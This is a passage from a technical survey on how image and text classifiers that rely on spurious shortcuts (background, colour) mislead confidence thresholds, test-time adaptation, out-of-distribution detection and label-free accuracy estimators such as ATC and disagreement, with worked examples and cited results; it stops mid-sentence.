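Group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues, removed most of the problem. It minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In models trained this way, worst-group accuracy rose consistently with the threshold, at close to the rate of the hypothetical even-handed classifier. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels during training, so it can't help a team that doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

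Wrong labels may explain some of the remaining confident errors. On MultiNLI, accuracy still dropped in two groups at very strict thresholds. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 had incorrect labels.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that thresholds also make a model abstain more often on under-represented groups, where uncertainty concentrates. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that small samples leave a model less sure. A model can have this problem and still make confident errors on conflict examples. In the invented example, a threshold of 88% leaves the model answering 93% of ordinary photographs and only 37% of conflict examples, and four-fifths of its answers on the conflict examples are wrong. A team that monitored only how often the model abstained on each group would miss these errors.

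It therefore helps to report accuracy and abstention separately for each group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends this, along with checking confidence scores for spurious correlations. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measures error and coverage by group for vision-language models under a single threshold.

Confidence can still be useful for finding errors in a mixed set of images. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) studied segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. On a version of Waterbirds, a model could outline a bird correctly but label it as the wrong type. When the correlation between bird and background in training rose from 50% to 95%, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type rose from 5.7% to 12.6% for a standard network.

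Achara and colleagues then sorted the test images by the entropy of the model's choice between the two bird types. Most of the mislabelling occurred in the images with the highest entropy, so reviewing uncertain images would have caught much of it. With the stronger correlation, errors also appeared among images with lower entropy. Their test pooled all four groups in equal numbers, so it doesn't show that confidence is reliable within the worst group. In the invented example, likewise, accuracy rises from 66% to 92% on the mixed target while it falls on the conflict examples.

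Group DRO also helped less with segmentation than with classification. It reduced the share of mislabelled pixels from 12.6% to 11.7% for one network but raised it from 10.0% to 11.5% for another.

### Why lowering entropy can make a model worse

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled data it receives in use. A common method, Tent, adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more confident. Other methods do the same but use only examples whose predictions already have low entropy, on the assumption that these predictions are probably right.

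*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that Tent raised a network's average accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet-C images from 18.0% to 43.1%. On Waterbirds, however, the same study found that the quarter of worst-group examples with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions, had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the most confident predictions suggested that the network had attended mainly to the bird when the prediction was right and more to the background when it was wrong.

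Tent lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 54.1%, while average accuracy only fell from 83.2% to 83.0%. Two methods that filter out high-entropy examples, EATA and SAR, did slightly worse than Tent in the worst group, at 52.4% and 53.4%. On Colored MNIST, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 9.8%.

The study explains the harm with a proposition about a linear classifier. Let v(x) be a list of the features in an example x, such as its shape and background, each between 0 and 1, and let ŷ be the predicted label, +1 or −1. Lowering the entropy on x changes the weights in the direction ŷ · v(x). It therefore changes the gap between the average scores of the two classes by a positive multiple of

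ŷ v(x) · (average v in class +1 − average v in class −1).

The study defines an example as harmful if this quantity is negative, because the update then brings the classes closer together.

Suppose that waterbirds are class +1 and that the target data reverse the usual backgrounds. The average waterbird scores 0.8 for waterbird shape and 0.2 for water, while the average landbird scores 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the landbird averages from the waterbird averages gives +0.6 for shape and −0.6 for water. The model labels two photographs as waterbirds. The first scores 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for water, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the model gives both features equal weight, it is equally confident about both photographs. The quantity is +0.42 for the first (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2) and −0.42 for the second, so updating on the first photograph helps the model while updating on the second harms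 it. Entropy can't distinguish the two because it depends only on the total score.

The proposition fits Colored MNIST better than Waterbirds. The correlation between colour and label reverses in the Colored MNIST target, but the Waterbirds test set only removes the correlation between bird and background, so the difference for water is about zero and the background no longer makes an example harmful in the proposition's sense. Worst-group accuracy may still fall because each update strengthens whatever features the confident examples contain, including the background. The proposition concerns the gap between class averages, which can grow while one group gets worse.

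### A score that destroys the object's shape

To detect predictions based on the background, *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* introduces a score that requires changing the image. The method cuts the image into patches, typically a 4 × 4 grid, and shuffles them. This breaks up the bird's shape but leaves much of the colour and texture in place. The score is

p(ŷ | original image) − p(ŷ | shuffled image),

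where ŷ is the label the model predicted for the original. A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on shape. If a model is 97% confident that a photograph shows a waterbird and still 95% confident after the shuffle, the score is only 0.02, and the prediction probably came from the water.

The resulting adaptation method, Destroy Your Object, learns mainly from examples with a large drop.

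| Worst-group accuracy | No adaptation | Tent | Destroy Your Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 64.9% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 20.1% | 9.8% | 67.4% |

The study also compared the scores as measures of confidence. It ranked worst-group examples on Waterbirds from most to least trustworthy under each score and averaged the error rate as it accepted more of them, so lower values are better. Entropy scored 56.3%, patch shuffling 14.8% and covering the centre of the image 13.8%. Covering the centre probably did best because the birds are usually in the middle. A version that altered the images without destroying the object scored 35.6%, so altering the image works best when it removes the core feature. On Waterbirds, the adaptation method even performed better without its entropy filter.

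This test assumes that shape is the core feature and that shuffling preserves the shortcut. Either assumption can be false. In CelebA, shuffling largely preserves hair colour, while a model that uses gender as a shortcut may depend on the shape of the face, so the score could favour the shortcut model. In the chest X-rays, the drain has a shape of its own, so shuffling would disrupt the shortcut too. The test therefore relies on knowledge about the task that isn't in the model's outputs, as do other tests that alter the input.

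### Images that contain only the shortcut

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a model was trained to recognise, such as a photograph of an empty beach given to a bird classifier. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag these inputs, often by looking for low confidence. This should be hard when the input contains a familiar shortcut. In the invented example, the evidence from an empty beach is zero for the bird and 1.47 for the background, so the model is 95% confident that the photograph shows a waterbird.

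Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a more general version. They considered a classifier that gives core and shortcut features the same weights in every training environment, as some methods for avoiding shortcuts aim to do. Such a classifier can still use a combination of shortcut features if there are no more environments than shortcut features. An input with no relevant core feature can then produce any level of confidence if its shortcut is strong enough.

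They tested this by training networks on Waterbirds with three strengths of correlation between bird and background. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, and measured how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. The unfamiliar images were either birdless landscapes, which contain only the shortcut, or pictures with neither birds nor the training backgrounds.

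| Unfamiliar images wrongly accepted | 50% correlation | 70% correlation | 90% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Assorted scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The evidence that a stronger correlation makes shortcut-only images harder to flag is weak. The share of these landscapes that detectors accepted rose by about 14 points between the first two settings and then stayed flat, and results varied by 12 or 13 points across only four training runs. Detectors already accepted 60% of the landscapes when the background carried no information about the bird, which means much of the difficulty comes from the backgrounds being familiar. The increase for assorted scenes, from 20% to 57%, is much clearer, but those images don't contain the shortcut.

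The predicted labels are stronger evidence that the networks relied on the background. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water landscapes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land landscapes as landbirds. A similar test used networks trained to identify grey hair in CelebA, where most grey-haired people in the training data were men. Those networks classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

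Using the network's internal features helped mainly with images that lacked the shortcut. One score measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class. At a correlation of 70%, ordinary confidence wrongly accepted 47.5% of the images without the shortcut, while this score accepted only 0.8%. It still accepted 69.4% of the landscapes, compared with 74.7% for ordinary confidence. The best of the five scores that Ming and colleagues tried on Waterbirds still accepted 58% of the landscapes.

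## When thresholded confidence works under a shortcut shift, and when it fails

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy by counting a model's confident predictions as correct. Garg and colleagues proved that in a simple task with a shortcut, ATC estimates target accuracy correctly however much the correlation between shortcut and label changes, even though a model that relies on the shortcut can be confident and wrong.

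The proof assumes that the model gives some weight to the core feature, that the core feature determines the label, and that the examples within each group have the same distribution in the source and target data. If any of these assumptions is false, ATC's accuracy estimate can be far off.

### The algorithm

ATC has three steps:

1. Choose a score that is higher when the model is more certain. Garg and colleagues tried the model's confidence and its negative entropy.
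2. Measure the model's error on labelled source validation data, and set a threshold so that the same share of those examples scores below it.
3. Take the share of target examples that score above the threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

If a model misclassifies 400 of 5,000 validation images, ATC sets the threshold so that 400 validation images score below it. If 1,500 of 10,000 target images then score below that threshold, ATC estimates an accuracy of 85%.

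With two classes, confidence and negative entropy rank the examples in the same order, so they give the same estimate. Temperature scaling, which calibrates a model by dividing its raw outputs by a constant, doesn't change that order. With more classes, the choice of score and the use of temperature scaling can both change the estimate.

ATC can estimate accuracy without identifying which predictions are wrong. Some wrong predictions score above the threshold and some right ones score below it, but ATC sets the threshold so that these two kinds of mistake are equally common on source data. Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work whenever they stay equally common in the target data, but checking whether they do requires target labels.

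### Why ATC can be exact under a correlation shift

The theorem uses an easy task of the kind that Nagarajan and colleagues studied. The core feature is uniformly distributed between γ and b for waterbirds, and between −b and −γ for landbirds. As before, the shortcut is +1 or −1, and a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the two features, with weight w_c on the core feature and w_s on the shortcut, both positive here. The absolute value of this sum determines the model's confidence.

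Let a be the strength of the core evidence, which lies between γ and b. On ordinary examples the two features agree, so the total has size w_s + w_c·a and the prediction is always right. On conflict examples they oppose each other, and the model is wrong whenever w_c·a is less than w_s.

All the errors are therefore conflict examples. The most confident error has a total of size w_s − w_c·γ, while the least confident ordinary example has one of size w_s + w_c·γ. The gap between them is

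2 × w_c × γ.

ATC sets its threshold so that as many examples fall below it as there are errors. A threshold at the most confident error would have every error at or below it, so ATC never sets the threshold higher than that, and no ordinary example falls below it. The share of conflict examples below the threshold therefore equals the share that the model gets wrong.

If the target data change only how common conflict examples are, both shares stay the same. Doubling the number of conflict examples then doubles both the true error and ATC's estimate of it.

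For example, let both weights be 1, and let the core evidence range from 0.2 to 2.2. The model is wrong on the 40% of conflict examples with core evidence below 1. ATC sets its threshold at 0.4, and 40% of conflict examples also fall below that threshold, namely those with core evidence between 0.6 and 1.4.

| Share of conflict examples | True accuracy | ATC | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
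| 5% (source) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 64% | 64% | 76% |

ATC estimates accuracy exactly in every row, even though it misjudges many individual examples. It counts the model's most confident errors, with core evidence between 0.2 and 0.6, as correct because they score above the threshold. It counts an equal number of correct predictions, with core evidence between 1 and 1.4, as wrong because they score below it. The two kinds of mistake cancel, so confidence can be misleading within the conflict group while the estimate stays accurate. In a simulation of the same kind of task, Garg and colleagues also found that ATC tracked accuracy as the correlation changed, while average confidence, the difference of confidences and disagreement did not.

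The proof holds even if the core values aren't equally likely, but it needs enough conflict examples in the validation data, because they determine the threshold. If the shortcut matches 95% of source labels, the theorem requires about 3,500 validation examples for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. With that many, it only guarantees that the estimate is within 17 percentage points of the truth. With 100,000 examples, the guarantee tightens to about three points.

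### A model that barely uses the core feature

The theorem holds for any positive core weight, but the gap that separates errors from ordinary examples shrinks in proportion to that weight. If the core weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.01, the model gets every conflict example wrong. The totals are then between 0.978 and 0.998 on conflict examples and between 1.002 and 1.022 on ordinary ones. The gap is 0.004, which corresponds to less than a tenth of a percentage point of confidence.

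ATC is still exact in theory, because the threshold fits into that gap. But suppose irrelevant details of each photograph, such as the lighting, also shift the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The predictions don't change, but the two groups now overlap almost completely. On a target with 50% conflict examples, the model is right 50% of the time, but ATC estimates its accuracy at 92%. With 90% conflict examples, the model is right 10% of the time and ATC estimates 89%.

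The theorem no longer applies when the core weight is zero. Without noise, the model is then equally confident about every example, and ATC returns the model's source accuracy on every target, as it did for the colour-only model on Colored MNIST. ATC is therefore least reliable for the models that depend most on the shortcut.

In this task, a model that uses only the core feature is always right, so both its true accuracy and its ATC estimate are 100%. ATC would still rank it above the shortcut model. This ranking can be wrong when the core feature is noisy.

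### A core feature that is sometimes misleading

If the core evidence is sometimes weak or misleading, the model also makes errors on ordinary examples, and some ordinary examples have low confidence. The threshold can then fall outside the conflict group.

The invented bird model used earlier to study confidence thresholds has this problem, because its evidence from the bird is noisy. On source data, 84% of its errors are conflict examples, but conflict examples make up only 44% of the images below ATC's threshold. The rest are ordinary photographs in which the bird was hard to identify.

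The model misclassifies 68% of conflict examples, but only 36% of them score below the threshold. So as conflict examples become more common, the true error grows much faster than the share of all examples that score below the threshold.

| Share of conflict examples | True accuracy, shortcut model | ATC, shortcut model | True accuracy and ATC, bird-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (source) | 96% | 96% | 84% |
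| 30% | 79% | 88% | 84% |
| 50% | 66% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% | 39% | 68% | 84% |

The bird-only model is more accurate once conflict examples exceed about 23% of the target, but ATC ranks it first only above about 41%, so between those points it ranks the worse model first. As with Colored MNIST, ATC misranks the models under moderate shifts, where its estimates look fairly good.

The theorem concerns the evidence that the network extracts from the photograph, so it isn't enough for the core feature to determine the label in principle. A network that sometimes misreads the bird is in the noisy case, even though anyone who knows birds can tell a mallard from a woodpecker.

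### Changes within a group

Garg and colleagues note that their method, ATC, can overestimate accuracy when the core feature's largest values are missing from the target data, which narrows the feature's range.

In the first example, suppose the core evidence now ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 instead of from 0.2 to 2.2, perhaps because the clearest photographs are missing. The model gets 80% of conflict examples wrong, but only 60% score below the threshold of 0.4. If conflict examples make up half the target, the true accuracy is 60%, but ATC estimates 70%.

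A milder narrowing, with an upper limit anywhere between 1.4 and 2.2, would leave the two kinds of mistake equally common, so ATC would stay exact. Removing the weakest evidence instead has the opposite effect, making ATC underestimate accuracy. If the core evidence ranges from 0.6 to 2.2, the model gets 25% of conflict examples wrong but ATC counts 50% as wrong.

Real correlation shifts can easily come with such changes. If waterbirds appear on land more often because a new camera stands in a forest, the trees may also hide more of each bird. A team would have to know that the conflict photographs in the target are about as easy to classify as those in the source.

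### The original experiments

Garg and colleagues also tested ATC on real networks. They kept one model fixed, varied the target data and averaged the absolute gap between estimated and true accuracy. The table gives some of these errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling and with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Target data | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement |
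|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| CivilComments | 7.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 6.6 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subtypes | 10.3 | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 |

ATC was clearly better than the alternatives available in 2022, but which score worked best with it depended on the type of shift. Using confidence instead of negative entropy would have reduced ATC's error on the ImageNet corruptions from 4.9 points to 2.5, but raised its error on the natural changes from 0.8 points to 2.2.

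The largest errors came from BREEDS, a group of datasets that includes Entity-13 and Nonliving-26. BREEDS merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and can test a model on subtypes it never saw in training, as if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a later paper, suggests why this is difficult for ATC. It compared new subtypes with image corruptions that reduced the model's accuracy by the same amount. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but by only 9.9 points on new subtypes. Conflict examples may cause a similar problem, since a model can also misclassify them when the image has no visible damage.

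We can infer little from these average errors about how ATC would rank models under a correlation shift. The ranking depends on whether ATC overestimates the accuracy of shortcut models more than that of sound ones, and an average over target sets for a single model doesn't show this.

The choice of target data is another limitation. Of the 99 target sets for ImageNet, 95 were corrupted copies of the original images. CivilComments came closest to a shortcut test, but Garg and colleagues selected its target sets by whether comments mentioned a given group of people, such as Christians. Selecting on this shortcut alone changes how often it occurs but doesn't reverse its relation to the label.

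### Later estimators

Most later methods try to correct overconfidence or use more of the model's outputs. They were tested mainly on corruptions, new image styles and changes in data collection.

Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), from Lu and colleagues, adds the assumption that each label is as frequent in the target data as in the source data. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Lu and colleagues showed that the error estimated from average confidence equals the movement needed to turn a model's probabilities into its own predicted labels. Those are the closest labels available, so the estimate is optimistic. COT instead calculates the movement needed to reach labels with the source frequencies, and its estimated error is never lower than the one from average confidence. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the movement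 for each example, much as ATC does to confidence.

COT helps when a failing model predicts some labels too often. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses a similar method with the training label frequencies as its reference. Most of its estimates stayed within 10 points of the true error rate, even when the frequencies of the detector's predicted labels drifted from the true ones. But a shortcut model can fail without changing how often it predicts each label. The colour-only model on Colored MNIST predicts each label half the time in every environment, so COT estimates its error at 15% whether the true error is 15% or 90%.

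*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MaNo score, which is calculated by raising each class probability to the fourth power, averaging the results over all examples and classes, and taking the fourth root. Models with confident predictions therefore score high. When a model looks uncertain overall, the method computes the probabilities with a gentler formula to limit the effect of overconfidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the score falls as a type of average entropy rises. They assume that a good decision boundary passes through regions with few examples, so examples far from the boundary are probably classified correctly. A shortcut can break this assumption by moving conflict examples far onto the wrong side. The paper's 12 test datasets included new subtypes from BREEDS but no correlation shift.

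Deng and colleagues favour the nuclear norm, which is higher when a model is confident and spreads its predictions over the classes. It is the sum of the singular values of the model's prediction matrix, which has one row per example and one column per class, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On Camelyon17, where ATC's ranking of tumour detectors was nearly useless, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.772 with true accuracy. But with two classes, any model that is fully confident and predicts each class half the time scores exactly 1, whatever its accuracy. A background model could therefore score 1 on a target with equal amounts of land and water.

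The 2026 tool from Li and colleagues extends ATC and similar methods by calibrating each class separately and combining several confidence scores. It calibrates by class because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In tests across 6,572 settings, it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods. The tests concerned changes in how images were acquired. Separate thresholds for waterbirds and landbirds wouldn't solve the shortcut problem, because each class still mixes ordinary and conflict examples in proportions that can change. Each group would need its own correction, and without labels a team can't tell which group a target image belongs to.

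The score from Achara and colleagues was tested under a correlation shift, but it flags individual images for review and doesn't estimate accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of the accuracy estimators. It evaluates ten methods, including ATC, COT, COTT, MaNo and the nuclear norm, using the worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert as target data. MaNo's rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.15 on Waterbirds, 0.46 on CelebA and −0.47 on CheXpert.

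COT's was −0.96 on Waterbirds, so it ranked the models almost exactly backwards. The target contained only waterbirds on land, while waterbirds make up about 23% of the training data. If a fully confident model labels every bird correctly, 77% of its predictions don't fit the training label frequencies, so COT estimates its accuracy at 23%. If it labels only 60% correctly, the mismatch falls to 37 points and the estimate rises to 63%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT assumes nearly unchanged label frequencies, so its failure here is probably due more to the target having only one label than to the shortcut.

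## Why models that share a shortcut agree with one another

The disagreement estimate depends only on how often two training runs predict different labels, so overconfidence doesn't directly affect it. It works well on many test sets, but it can fail badly when both runs have learned the same shortcut, because they then make the same mistakes.

### When disagreement equals error

Two models that are each wrong on 10% of examples could disagree on anywhere from 0%, if their mistakes are identical, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same example. When Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights, pairs of networks disagreed on 30.7% of test images, close to the average error of 33.7%.

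Jiang and colleagues explained this with a theorem about the ensemble of all the models that repeated training could produce. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, among all images that a share q of the models labels "waterbird", a share q really are waterbirds, and the same holds for every class and every value of q. They proved that if the ensemble is class-wise calibrated on a distribution, the expected disagreement between two of the models equals the expected error of one model on that distribution.

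The proof for two classes takes all the images with the same q. One of two random runs predicts waterbird and the other landbird with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Because of calibration, a share q of these images are waterbirds, which a random run gets wrong with probability 1 − q. The rest are landbirds, which it gets wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. Since expected error and expected disagreement are equal at every q, they are equal over the whole distribution.

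If q is 0.9, for example, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 18%. The rates can differ on individual images, because a random run is wrong 10% of the time on each waterbird in this set and 90% of the time on each landbird. In a calibrated ensemble, the true label behaves like the prediction of one more run, so on average two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong.

The theorem also applies when the target data differ from the training data, provided the ensemble is calibrated on the target data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Pretrained networks approximately satisfied the equality for most combinations of training and target data. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

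### Calibration on the target data

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that this reasoning is circular. They showed that the disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities, so assuming calibration on the target comes close to assuming the conclusion. Measuring that calibration requires target labels, which would let a team measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the published version of their paper.

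Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration isn't stable. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As they included images with more disagreement, calibration worsened on both test sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement still helped predict error, although the calibration theorem couldn't explain why.

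A shared shortcut causes a different problem, because networks that share one can be badly calibrated even on images where they almost all agree.

### Two runs that follow the same background

Suppose that each of two runs labels a bird according to its background 95% of the time and chooses the other label 5% of the time, because of irrelevant details such as the lighting. The two runs depart from the background independently. They disagree when exactly one of them follows it, which happens on

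2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of images.

If 90% of target images are conflict examples, following the background is wrong on those images and right on the other 10%. The error of each run is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%.

The disagreement estimate is therefore too low by 76.5 percentage points.

In source data with 5% conflict examples, the error is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, the same as the disagreement rate. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, the ensemble is also perfectly calibrated on this data, since 95% of runs predict waterbird when the background is water and 95% of those birds are waterbirds. A team that tested the disagreement estimate on its source data would therefore find it accurate. In the target data, 95% of runs still predict waterbird when the background is water, but only 10% of the birds against that background are waterbirds.

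Training more runs doesn't help in this example, because the average disagreement between pairs stays at 9.5%. A majority vote of three runs picks the background's label on 99.3% of images, which raises the error from 86% to 89%.

Choosing a training method by how little its runs disagree can also favour the wrong method. Suppose a second method produces runs that classify images by the bird and are right 92% of the time, with independent errors. Two of these runs disagree on 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.7% of images, although each is wrong on only 8%. A team that prefers less disagreement will choose the method whose runs follow the background.

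### Why separate runs learn the same shortcut

Random seeds change a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples, but not which features are easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows.

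In one of their artificial datasets, each example has 50 features. A single cut-off on the first feature separates the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs. Every feature predicts the label perfectly by itself, and a network that combined them could leave a wider margin between the classes. The trained networks used only the first feature.

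Shah and colleagues then built an image version by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. To find out which part the networks used, they replaced one part at a time with a random draw from the dataset, which removed its relation to the label. Randomising the digit left the networks unable to distinguish the classes, but randomising the vehicle did not affect how well they separated them. This happened with all four architectures they tried.

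If someone swapped the two digits in the target images, all these networks would get nearly every label wrong while agreeing with one another, so comparing architectures would not reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues also found that the networks stayed confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one, and that averaging several networks did not reduce the bias.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another version, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits a model that uses only this feature to 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on the simple feature, although the complex features predicted every label.

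These datasets make one feature much simpler than the others, so they probably exaggerate how uniform real networks are. Standard networks trained on Waterbirds, for example, also use the bird to some extent. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks trained on Waterbirds, which has more realistic images, depended on only a small number of directions in the input data. This is consistent with simplicity bias, although some of those directions might not be shortcuts.

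How often a feature occurs also seems to matter. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last layer and matched them across networks by correlation. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features also tended to share more mistakes. A background that accompanies 95% of waterbirds is a frequent feature, so we would expect most runs to learn it.

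Jiang, Baek and Kolter used these observations to build a mathematical model in which the rate of disagreement between two networks equals their error rate. The model does not assume calibration. In the model, data contain common and rare features, and each network learns a sample of them. A network classifies an image correctly if it has learned any of the image's features, and otherwise it guesses. Two networks that have learned some of the same features tend to make the same guess. In simulations, agreement stayed close to accuracy when the ratio of common to rare features was fixed.

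The model predicted that changing which images are in the dataset could break the equality between agreement and accuracy. The researchers tested this by dividing CIFAR-10 into five groups according to how blue the images were. Within each group, the training and test images came from the same distribution, yet agreement exceeded accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the middle group, for example, the networks were right on 59% of images but agreed on 69%.

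The model assumes that a learned feature never points to the wrong label, so it leaves out conflict examples. It can explain why networks share guesses, but not how a shared background leads them to the same confident error.

In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) looked at such errors in photographs. They scored each image by the entropy of the average prediction of ten networks, averaged again over training. A low score means that the networks consistently favoured one class. Some low-scoring errors came from wrong labels. Others came from shortcuts tied to a single class; for example, the sea led networks to classify planes as ships.

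The networks were divided between several classes on images with high scores. These images often had features common to many classes, such as a white background, and lacked clear features of their own class. Images with high scores accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on three variants of CIFAR-10. Disagreement would therefore have revealed much of the problem in those datasets, but it would reveal much less in a collection of mostly images of planes over the sea.

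### Runs that learn different features

Separate training runs don't always learn the same shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on similar test data, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence doesn't entail the second, but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does.

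*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these runs, one that used sentence structure with some success and one that treated the sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Later work on the same 100 models found that the two groups lay in separate regions of low training loss. Small random differences in training had apparently led the runs to different solutions that fitted the source data equally well.

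Whether disagreement reveals the error depends on how common each solution is. Suppose a share f of runs always follows the shortcut and the rest always follow the core feature. On conflict examples, the average error is f, and the average disagreement between two runs is 2f(1 − f).

| Share of runs that follow the shortcut | Average error on conflict examples | Average disagreement on conflict examples |
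|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% |

Disagreement matches the error when half the runs use the shortcut, but it falls as more of them use it. It also can't show which group is right, since swapping the two groups would leave it unchanged.

Training more models helps in this kind of pool. If 95% of runs follow the shortcut, two runs will both follow it about 90% of the time, and the team will see no disagreement. Among 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one follows the core feature. That run will stand out on conflict examples, and a team that looks at those images may discover the shortcut. If the team instead keeps the model that agrees most with the rest, it will discard the one that follows the core feature.

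Ensembles can also improve accuracy when their members rely on different shortcuts. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog on grass. In the training data, camels were brown and cows stood on grass. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and its scores for dog, cow and camel are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another uses shape and fur colour, and its scores are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts a dog.

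Lin and colleagues tested this with a version of Colored MNIST that had ten digit classes and 32 coloured patches, each a separate shortcut. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit. In the target data, each patch was given a random colour with probability p. They trained two networks from different starting weights and averaged their outputs.

| Probability p that a patch's colour is random | First network | Second network | Average of both |
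|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Each network had learned only some of the patches, so the average used more of them and depended less on any one. The benefit shrank from about seven points to less than three as the shift became more severe. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one coloured patch, averaging hardly helped because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

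Waterbirds is closer to the version with one patch. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combined a standard model with a more robust one after calibrating both on source data. On 11 natural shifts, the combination performed about as well as the better of the two models, but it did not match the better model on versions of Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments in which the shortcut reversed. Calibration on source data gives a model more influence when it is confident, and a shortcut model can remain confident when the shortcut is misleading.

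A team can also train models to disagree, though *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that error bounds based on such models can be invalid if training finds too little disagreement.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed a method that doesn't require disagreement to equal error. It builds on accuracy on the line, the near-linear relation between source and target accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that when this pattern holds for neural networks, the agreement rates between pairs of networks lie near almost the same line. A team can therefore find the line without target labels:

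1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on source data and on target data.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
3. If the line fits well, use it to predict each model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

Before fitting the line, the method transforms every rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because this makes the relation straighter. The fitted line is

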